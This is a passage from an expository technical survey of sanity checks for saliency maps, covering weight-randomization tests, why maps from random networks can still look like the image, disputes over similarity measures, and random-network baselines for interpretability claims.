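The comparison between saliency maps and the edge detector's output relies partly on visual inspection, even though it is meant to show that visual inspection can mislead. That is enough for a counterexample, which only has to show that a convincing map can be produced without a model. An edge detector will outline the bird in a photograph of a bird, whatever label the classifier gives the picture. Someone who knows that the classifier answered "bird" may then mistake the outline for the reason, which Adebayo and colleagues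 describe as a risk of confirmation bias.

We therefore can't trust a map just because it highlights the right object. A good explanation of a correct classification would often do that, but so would a drawing of the image's edges. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that we can't tell the two apart just by looking at the maps, and that some saliency methods may in effect be doing image processing.

### Object detectors

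An object detector labels each object it finds in a picture and draws a box around it, so every object has a class and four box coordinates to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated both tests on object detectors, using guided backpropagation and IG, each with and without SmoothGrad.

The weight test used 15 images and three detectors trained on everyday scenes (Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0). The weights were randomized from the last layers backwards, and the change in the maps was measured with SSIM. The maps were also scored by eye on six criteria, such as whether the method acted like an edge detector once the weights were random, or still highlighted only the object in question. EfficientDet-D0 got the full 7 points with all four methods, and SSD got 5. Faster R-CNN got 5 with IG but only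 1 with guided backpropagation. Adding SmoothGrad did not change any score.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. The full score for guided backpropagation on EfficientDet-D0 is consistent with the 2018 result, because this detector has no ReLUs. The special rule of guided backpropagation therefore never applies, and the method reduces to the plain gradient. The score counts as another pass for the gradient and isn't evidence in favour of guided backpropagation.

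The paper is also inconsistent about what passed. Its discussion says all the methods pass the weight test because the maps changed, but its conclusion says only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests and SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights. For Faster R-CNN, which also fails according to the conclusion, the similarity measure complicates the verdict. With random weights, its maps show a checkerboard pattern that shifts across the image, but SSIM stays fairly high for guided backpropagation because the patterns resemble each other.

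For the label test, the researchers trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris, using random class labels and box coordinates with added noise. They judged that every method passed, although for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture. The study used few images and relied heavily on scoring by eye, so it can't rank the methods. Its most useful finding is that the same method can behave differently on different architectures, so a method that passes on Inception v3 may fail on another model.

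### Transformers and other recent tests

Adebayo and colleagues presented their results as curves. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives numbers for a similar cascade on 565 ImageNet photographs, using two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table compares each trained network's maps with those at the end of the cascade. Each cell gives the absolute Spearman correlation, then the HOG correlation.

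| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not tested |
| IG | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| ε-LRP | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |

The pattern agrees with the 2018 results. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps keep little or no similarity, while IG and ε-LRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation closely related to gradient times input, keep some on all three networks. On the transformer, the plain gradient maps lose all rank similarity, and the IG maps keep about as much as they do on the convolutional networks. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 are far from 1, so the IG maps made before and after the weights are destroyed share only part of their structure.

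Another version of relevance propagation, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, has the highest rank correlation on the transformer, 0.45. *Playing the Network Backward* reports this poor result, although it also proposes a new mathematical account of the method.

LIME, which needs no gradients, divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and estimates how much each patch matters. Because the patches come from the photograph, LIME's maps contain its edges whatever the network computes, as the edge detector's do. These shared edges explain LIME's HOG correlation of 0.86 on both VGG-16 and the transformer.

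The cascade did not randomize the normalization layers or, in the transformer, the weights that compute the queries, keys and values for attention. These trained parts may account for some of the remaining similarity, perhaps including the 0.15 for plain gradients on ResNet-50. The table contains no signed correlations, so it can't show whether the signs of the IG scores were scrambled, as they were in 2018. Guided backpropagation was not among the methods tested.

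*Playing the Network Backward* also measured the change in the backward pass itself. It treats the pass as a collection of weighted paths from the output to the pixels, and compares the paths in two networks on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (none in common). After full randomization, the paths differed from the original ones about as much as those of two unrelated random networks differ from each other, with distances of 0.94 or more. Some maps still kept part of their structure, because much of the change disappeared when the paths were combined into one score per pixel. The paper acknowledges that this is still a problem for the maps, since a user sees only the pixel scores.

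New methods can still fail the weight-randomization test badly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes SplitLRP, which rewrites a network as the difference of two convex functions and applies relevance propagation to the parts. Randomizing the weights in the last three layers of VGG-16 left SplitLRP's maps almost identical to the originals (Spearman correlation of about 1.00, HOG correlation of about 0.99).

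The choice of similarity measure matters on transformers too. In a test on a small vision transformer for medical images, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that IG's maps changed the most when all the weights were randomized, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 between the old and new maps. The model's built-in map seems to fail the test by cosine similarity, at 0.96, but the rank correlation between its old and new maps was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 11%, against 10% by chance.

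Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the scores are positive and close together. If two patches score 1.1 and 0.9 before the weights are destroyed, and 0.9 and 1.1 after, their ranking is reversed, but the cosine similarity is still 0.98.

Scores can also shrink instead of rearranging. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, ran the cascade on a transformer-based forecasting model for three targets, including humidity over a region of the Alps. Similarity to the original maps fell as the randomization moved from the output towards the input. Once it reached the encoder and the tokenizer, which first process the weather data, every method's scores fell to almost nothing, leaving hardly any pattern to compare.

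## Why can a map look right when the weights are random?

A saliency map depends on the photograph as well as the weights, and randomizing the weights doesn't change the photograph. Features of the photograph can still appear in the map because the method multiplies by the pixel values, because the network is convolutional, or because the method changes the rules of backpropagation.

### Multiplication by the input

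Adebayo and colleagues tested how much of a gradient-times-input map comes from the image alone. They multiplied a fixed image x element by element with two random vectors, u and v, which stood in for the gradients of two unrelated networks, and compared the results, x⊙u and x⊙v. They report that the structure of the input dominates the gradient, especially in sparse images, where most pixels are zero.

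Take an image with four white pixels (value 1) and six black ones (value 0):

| | White 1 | White 2 | White 3 | White 4 | Each black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⊙u | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| x⊙v | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |

The signed rank correlation of the two maps is exactly 0. If we ignore the signs, it is 0.85, even though the white pixels come in opposite orders of size (4, 1, 3, 2 in one map and 2, 3, 1, 4 in the other). All the similarity comes from the black pixels, which score zero whatever the gradient is.

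The same reasoning gives a formula for large images. Suppose a share p of the pixels is white, the rest are black, and u and v are independent. Without signs, the black pixels tie at the bottom of both rankings, and the white pixels are in random order above them. If we scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, the average white pixel ranks 1/2 above the average black one. This gap contributes p(1 − p)/4 to the variance of the ranks, and both maps share it. The order of the white pixels contributes another p³/12, which the maps don't share. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total:

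expected correlation without signs ≈ 3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²)

The correlation without signs is 0.98 if 20% of the pixels are white, 0.86 at 50% and 0 at 100%. The expected signed correlation is always 0 if u and v are equally likely to be negative or positive. So a high correlation without signs on handwritten digits is very weak evidence about the network. The effect is weaker in photographs because few of their pixels are exactly zero.

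IG has the same weakness because it multiplies by the distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, IG equals gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums). Scaling down the input in such a network scales down every activation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path and the gradient stays the same. With a white baseline, white pixels would always score zero, and even a random network's map would show the dark parts of the picture.

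### Edges from a single convolution

A plain gradient isn't multiplied by anything, but convolution can still bring out edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a very small network. It slides one 3×3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

S = sum over all positions (i, j) of ReLU(z_ij)

z_ij = sum over k and m of w_km · x_(i−k, j−m)

Here k and m each run from −1 to 1. Away from the border, the pixel x_ij enters nine of these sums, once with each weight of the filter. It affects the output through the sum z_(i+k, j+m) at the rate w_km if that unit is active, and not at all if the unit is off. Writing a = 1 for an active unit and a = 0 for one that is off, we get

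∂S/∂x_ij = sum over k and m of a_(i+k, j+m) · w_km

The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on the weights and on which of the nine units around it are active. In an evenly lit area, all nine units receive the same sum, so they are all active or all inactive, and every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, the filter covers both bright and dark pixels, which can switch some units on or off. The gradient is then the sum of a different set of weights, which makes the edge stand out in the map.

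Suppose an image has brightness 1 on the left and 3 on the right. Since the brightness doesn't change from top to bottom, only the total weight in each column of the filter matters. Let these totals be 1 for the pixels to the left of a position, −4 for the pixels at that position and 2 for the pixels to its right. In the dark area, the sum is 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, so the units are off. In the last dark column, C in the table, the sum is 1·1 − 4·1 + 2·3 = 3, so the units are active. They are off everywhere else.

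| Image column | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient with filter totals 2, −4, 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with filter totals −2, 4, −1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The two filters have opposite weights, but both maps are flat except around the edge. An edge appears only if the change in brightness switches at least one unit, so some edges will be missing. If all nine weights are positive and no pixel is negative, no unit turns off and the map is flat. But with random weights, all nine have the same sign in only one filter out of 256.

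Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in stacks of convolutional layers. If so, its effect on plain gradients must be weak, since gradient maps from deep networks with random weights had little or no similarity to the originals. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) also found no correlation between pixel gradients before and after training. That doesn't rule out shared edges, because gradients can be large at the same edge and still have unrelated signs. Averaging may make the edges easier to see. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) remarks that in the 2018 maps, SmoothGrad on the randomized network became a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

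### How guided backpropagation copies the image

Researchers at first saw the sharpness of guided backpropagation maps as a strength. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) praised the method in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* for producing the sharpest pictures of the features that matter for a classification. They also observed that more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps.

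Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a different reason for the sharpness. They analyse a network with random weights centred on zero, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the logits. For each small patch of the image, the backward pass adds up copies of the filters, each multiplied by the signal that reaches it from the logit. The gradient includes only the copies whose units are active, a deconvnet only those with a positive signal, and guided backpropagation only those that meet both conditions.

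A patch of two pixels with the values (1, 0) shows the effect. Suppose there are six filters, (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1) and their opposites, and each occurs twice, once with a backward signal of +1 and once with −1. The first three filters are active on this patch, and they add up to (3, 0). In the gradient, the copies with +1 and −1 cancel, leaving (0, 0). In the deconvnet, each filter cancels with its opposite, which also leaves (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive copies of the active filters, which gives (3, 0), the same direction as the patch. For the patch (0, 1), the active filters are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and guided backpropagation gives (0, 2). Reversing all the signals, as another class might, leaves these results the same.

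With many random filters, the cancellation works on average. We can split each filter into a part along the patch y and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles doesn't affect whether the unit is active, so it is equally likely to point either way and averages out. The part along y is positive in every active filter. If the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation c, the average over all filters, counting inactive ones as zero, is

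average = (c / √(2π)) · y / |y|

where |y| is the length of the patch vector. The positive signals have an average above zero, so guided backpropagation preserves this direction. Adding up the overlapping patches then gives approximately the whole image. Nie and colleagues assume here that all patches have the same length. If they don't, the division by |y| gives faint patches as much weight as strong ones, so the copy should keep the pattern within each patch better than the contrast between patches.

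Small filters help because the average needs many filters relative to the number of values in a patch. For a 3×3 filter over three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected layer has to recover the whole image at once. In their tests on a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture in a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise in a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units. Even on a smaller image, 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

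The deconvnet needs max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window. The backward pass sends its signal only to the unit that max-pooling selected, and that unit is usually active. Max-pooling therefore roughly replaces the deconvnet's missing condition that only active units pass the signal back. Adding a max-pooling layer to the random network turned the deconvnet's map from noise into a recognisable picture. The replacement is imperfect because a window can contain no active unit, or several active units of which only one gets the signal. Nie and colleagues think this may explain the odd textures in deconvnet maps.

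When the network is trained, the map reproduces only part of the image. Filters in the first layer respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues tested this on the classifier VGG-16 by loading its trained weights up to a chosen layer and leaving the rest random. The map kept losing background as they added trained convolutional layers, but hardly changed once they loaded the final, fully connected layers, which turn the detected features into class scores. They also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

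These results conflict with the finding in the previous section that guided backpropagation maps don't change no matter how much of the network is random. If a random network copies the whole picture and a trained one drops the background, the maps should differ. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain the conflict in *When Explanations Lie*. They confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized. The corrected maps change when the early layers are randomized, but still not when only the last ones are, and those layers decide between the classes. The 2018 finding is therefore too strong as stated, but the methods still fail to explain the network's choice of class.

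### How information from later layers disappears

Sixt and colleagues found a different failure in methods that pass back only positive contributions. These include the α1β0 version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. All three use the z⁺ rule, which divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −5 to a neuron, they receive 75%, 25% and 0% of its score.

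For each layer, a matrix of these shares turns the scores of the layer's outputs into scores for its inputs. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. Consider a network with two pixels, two classes and three layers:

Z1 = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

Z2 = [0.6 0.3; 0.4 0.7]

Z3 = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6]

A semicolon separates the rows. The backward pass starts at the output with Z3 and ends at the pixels with Z1, so the map is Z1·Z2·Z3 times the starting scores. The columns of the product are the maps for the two classes:

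| Matrix | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Gap in the first pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| Z1·Z2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.09 |
| Z1·Z2·Z3 | (0.562, 0.438) | (0.526, 0.474) | 0.036 |

Each new column is a weighted average of the old ones, so the columns can only move closer together. If we randomize the last layer, replacing Z3 with any other matrix of shares, the first pixel's share will still lie between 0.49 and 0.58. In a deeper network, this range would be narrower.

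Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, in which all columns point in the same direction. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. In simulations with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the product converged to within the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

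The effect is also strong in trained networks. For a picture containing a cat and a dog, VGG-16's α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues also started the backward pass from pairs of unrelated random scores, using 200 images for each network. For most altered rules, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

Negative numbers prevent this convergence. For example, Z1 turns the starting scores (1, −1) into (0.3, −0.3), which no average of its columns can produce. Gradients contain negative numbers, so they don't converge. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because its positive and negative scores can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too.

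The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation or RectGrad, a related method that removes all but the largest backward signals. Both methods apply a threshold to the signal, so their backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices. The table summarizes the causes.

| Methods | How the image enters the map | Do later layers still shape the map? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Edges from convolution, usually faint | Yes |
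| Gradient times input, ε-LRP, IG, DeepLIFT | Multiplication by the input or its distance from a baseline | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Multiplication by the last feature maps | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation, RectGrad, deconvnet with max-pooling | Partial copy of the image | Hardly |
| LRP α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Positive contributions, which depend on the activations | Hardly |

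Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that one explanation covers both groups of altered rules. Each rule discards negative terms, which leaves weights that point towards the input, and this happens with random weights that have no preferred direction as well as with normally distributed ones. As evidence against the rank-one account, they report that the maps lost much of their content when almost all the weights in the top layers of VGG-16 were removed instead of randomized. But this may not contradict Sixt and colleagues, who say that convergence in convolutional layers can be mostly local. If so, later layers can still make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, but not change the details within them.

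### What the map still describes

A map from a random network can still contain information about the image and the architecture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) measured how much a classifier's output changes when the highest-scoring parts of an image are deleted. Maps from a fully randomized network did slightly better on this test than random noise, but much worse than maps from the trained network.

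With trained weights, guided backpropagation also shows what gets through the convolutional layers. Zheng and colleagues fed its maps back into an image classifier. When the evidence for the original class stayed strong, the original classification was more likely to be correct. The maps had evidently kept details that the network could use, but this doesn't show which of those details led to the prediction of one class over another.

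If a guided backpropagation map of a zebra shows crisp stripes, the network may have learned to detect stripes, but random filters would reproduce them too, so the map is little evidence of a learned concept. The outline of an object can be just as misleading. Sixt and colleagues point to earlier work in which convolutional networks classified a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Because the altered backward rules tend to highlight contours, a map of that figure could outline the cat even though the network relied on the texture. The bias towards edges can also hide pixels that matter. *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) had to modify guided backpropagation to show that a network was using pixels far from any edge.

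## Does passing or failing the randomization test settle the matter?

Researchers disagree about which methods passed the 2018 tests. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients (IG) as passing both, while Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, write that it fails on images. Both cite the same experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. Later studies show that the result can change with how researchers compare the maps, which images they use and which layers they randomize, sometimes for reasons unrelated to whether a method depends on the network.

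### Photographs and sentences

Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized an Inception network from the top down and compared ordinary IG with a version that omits the multiplication by the distance from the baseline. The structural similarity (SSIM) between maps from before and after randomization was almost half as high without the multiplication as with it. But randomizing the last layer alone brought the rank correlation to about zero for both versions. A tester using SSIM would therefore prefer the version without the multiplication, while one using rank correlation would pass both.

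On text, the typical similarity between old and new scores was close to zero whether or not IG included the multiplication. The model was BERT, a transformer that the researchers had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The score of a token is a sum over all the values in its embedding, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel. A sentence also has nothing like the black background of a handwritten digit, which scores zero in any network. A failure on images therefore doesn't carry over to language models. The study averaged over only ten inputs, though, so it can't show how much the results vary.

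Some of the change in an IG map may also be numerical error, because computing IG from a limited number of points works badly if the gradient jumps around. On Inception, a measure of how poorly the scores predict changes in the output rose from about 3 to more than 12 million during the randomization. Larger outputs may explain part of this rise, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues also suspect that the random network was less smooth, which made the approximation less accurate. They note that this depends on how the tester draws the random weights, although they tried only one way.

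### Images with one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that failing the randomization test on images of handwritten digits is not evidence against a saliency method. The digit is the only object in the image, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a random network that responds to the digit at all may produce a similar map. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

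Yona and Greenfeld describe the test as confounded, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Their formal argument isn't quite convincing. The test compares two maps of the same image, and by the rule they cite, holding the image fixed already blocks confounding through the choice of images. But their practical point doesn't depend on the formal argument. How much a map changes depends on the task, so a small change on one task doesn't show that the method ignores the weights on every task.

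To demonstrate this, they designed tasks on which a correct map has to differ from that of a random network:

- In the half-digit task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. On complete digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- In the digit-and-shape task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object that it had to name.
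- In the image-pair task, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. After fine-tuning, a network reached 77% accuracy, and its maps highlighted only the espresso. Maps from the same network before fine-tuning, and from a random one, highlighted both pictures.

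Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both succeeded on the two tasks with several objects. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

The experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on training, but they offer only example maps, without similarity scores. Sixt and colleagues found that the method hardly reflects the last layers, and the experiments don't address this weakness. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks with different training, so the earlier layers could have learned to ignore the baboon. A harder test would compare one network's maps for two classes in the same picture.

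### Noise that looks like sensitivity

A method can also pass because its maps are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace this to the way SSIM compares two patches A and B. One of its factors is

(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where cov is the covariance, var is the variance and C is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, this factor is smallest when it is zero. Random noise achieves that, so a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible result although it contains no information about the network.

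Suppose the maps of a trained and a random network each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6. If we ignore C, the factor is 0.6. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to both maps doubles the variances but leaves the covariance the same, so the factor falls to 0.3. The noise makes the method look more sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues show that rank correlation and a normalized squared difference have the same flaw.

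This matters for plain gradients, which vary almost like noise in deep ReLU networks. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a smooth version of the test. It averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, before and after the randomization, and then compares the two averages. Averaging increased their similarity most for gradient-based methods and barely changed it for guided backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues would expect. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

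Discarding part of a map can also help a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input by using the gradients of all the logits to make the labels compete for each pixel, then setting the scores of the eliminated pixels to zero. In a random network, the pixels that remain are presumably close to a random selection, which would lower the similarity to the trained network's map even if their scores still depended on the image as before. The paper itself calls for less disruptive tests.

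### What survives when only the top layers are random

For most of the original weight test, the lower layers keep their trained weights. If these layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so a correct map must give that pixel a low score before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with relevance propagation on VGG-16, keeping the weights up to layer 12 and drawing the rest at random. The outline of a fish and a golf flagstick still stood out, while a lake and some grass still scored low.

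Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives 10 large activations and 40 small ones, and each large activation is at least five times as big as any small one. If the large ones together raise the neuron's sum, a theorem by Binder and colleagues puts the probability that the small ones raise it at least as much at no more than

1/2 − arctan(5 / √(40/10)) / π ≈ 0.12

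So the parts of an image that strongly activate the last trained layer will probably dominate the map whatever random layers follow.

In some networks, randomizing a layer hardly changes the output. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly related, and the relevance maps barely changed. A method that produced a very different map would be misleading, because the network still computed nearly the same thing.

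*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomized a classifier's layers from the top down and compared the resulting maps with the originals on 40 images of apple plants. With the last layer and one more block random, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, against 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. But the correlation dropped to 0.32 once further blocks were random, and was 0.26 for a fully random network. It should have stayed high if the photograph alone were responsible, so information from the trained lower layers explains the pattern better.

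Randomizing from the bottom up avoids this problem, because random early layers scramble everything that later layers receive. Hedström and colleagues found that every method's maps then changed more, including those of guided backpropagation. The differences between methods also shrank, though the methods' ranking hardly changed. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first step, whether randomization began at the top or the bottom, so a network can lose its ability to classify while keeping much of what determines a map.

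### Rankings that disagree

Many researchers rank methods by how much their maps change in the randomization test, and these rankings conflict with the results of another common test. Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph, one after another, with blurred copies. If those patches matter to the prediction, the class probability should fall quickly. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and IG, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomization test.

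Binder and colleagues take this as a sign that the randomization ranking is wrong, but the blurring test has its own bias. Blurring changes edges much more than smooth areas, so a method that outlines edges may do well regardless of what the network has learned. The comparison doesn't include an edge detector, which would have been a useful control. Still, unlike the randomization test, the blurring test doesn't have to replace the trained network with one nobody would use.

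Hedström and colleagues also propose an efficient version of the test, which avoids both the layer order and the similarity measures. It randomizes the whole network at once and asks whether the map has become more complex. To measure complexity, it sorts the pixel scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, H = −Σ p_i·log p_i, where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is

(H of the random network's map − H of the trained network's map) / H of the trained network's map

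A map whose scores fall into four bins with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If randomizing the network spreads the scores evenly over the bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the result is the relative increase, 0.47. The idea is that a random network gives less certain answers, so a faithful map should look less ordered too.

This fixes one fault but introduces another, because the bins don't record where the pixels are. If randomization moved every score to a different pixel, the map would be completely different, but the entropy would stay the same and the result would be zero. The efficient version therefore measures how the spread of scores changes, not whether the map still marks the same places.

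The rankings changed considerably. Guided backpropagation moved above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. None of the ten methods was best on all four combinations of dataset and network. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a map of random numbers, which should come last. It ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings it still came narrowly ahead of Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP, which is a good reason not to choose a method by its rank.

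They also rated the tests from 0 to 1, giving higher ratings to tests that ignore small disturbances and react to large ones. In each of the 16 comparisons, one of the new versions rated highest, the efficient one in nine and the smooth one in seven. But these ratings ranged only from 0.55 to 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original, and many of the differences are within the margin of variation.

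Both groups still accept that a map should change when the weights do. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes, not to compare methods that pass. By that standard, every method Hedström and colleagues tested passes, including guided backpropagation.

### Random networks as a comparison for other methods

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites work in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits (sets of components that are supposed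 to carry out a task) gave plausible results on random networks. Even causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to steps of an algorithm and checks the match with interventions, can find an algorithm in a random network.

The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They should also report the uncertainty and compare the result with explicit alternatives. An alternative could be a fully random network, a network with only some random layers, or a checkpoint from early in training. If B random networks serve as the comparison, the p-value is

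p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. At a threshold of 5%, up to one random network in 20 will still pass by chance, so it is too strong to claim, as the paper does, that no dead-salmon results can remain after a test against fully random networks.

Its own experiments concern probes only, each with 100 random networks:

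| What the probe predicts | Model | What was random in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All weights | Every layer beat guessing, but none significantly beat the random networks |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Coordinates of a named place | Pythia-160M, a small language model | All layers after the embeddings | The last layers clearly beat the random networks |

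BERT may still have information about sentiment despite the film-review result. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The comparison therefore measures only what the trained layers add to what a probe can read from the words alone. For places, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings.

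The proposal is harder to apply to saliency maps. For attribution, the paper suggests scoring each network by how well its map predicts the effects of interventions on that network. But a perfect method would get the top score on every network, trained or random, so p would be 1 and the method would seem no better than chance. In a linear model, for example, gradient times input gives exactly the effect of setting each input to zero, whatever the weights are. The test needs a score that refers to the concept, such as the share of the map that falls on a zebra's stripes.

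Random networks can also provide a reference for judging how similar two maps are. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, randomizes all the weights with five different seeds and compares the random networks' IG maps with each other and with the trained network's map. This is a better reference than the pure noise that Adebayo and colleagues used.

Doing better than a random network also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B leaves the output unchanged, so A alone seems to explain the behaviour. But switching off A also leaves the output unchanged, so B alone seems to explain it equally well. It takes a different intervention to show that both units matter. When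 the input is 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output to 1.

### What a failure or a pass shows

A failed test counts against a method if the randomization changed something the user wants to know about and a correct map would have shown the change. Adebayo and colleagues similarly limited their original claim to tasks that depend on the model or the data.

Guided backpropagation's failure when the last layers are randomized is therefore evidence against using it to explain why a network answered "cat" and not "dog" for a photograph of both animals. It is little evidence about whether the map shows which details get through the early layers, because those layers were intact.

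Passing the test shows less than failing it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test among measures of fidelity, but a method can pass without being faithful to the network in any useful sense. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw a map from the numbers. The same network would always get the same map, and changing a single weight would produce an unrelated one. The program would pass any test that looks for a drop in similarity, although its scores would not show which pixels matter. Plain gradients also pass, but the reason to believe they describe the network is that they are defined as rates of change.

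## When the right answer is known, do the maps find it?

To check whether a map marks the pixels a network used, researchers need to know which pixels those were, and ordinary photographs don't come with that information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a map contains a score for every pixel while the network gives only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores could account for it. Some researchers instead delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much worse the network does. Others build datasets in which only a planted feature predicts the label, so an accurate network must be using it.

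### Removing pixels and retraining

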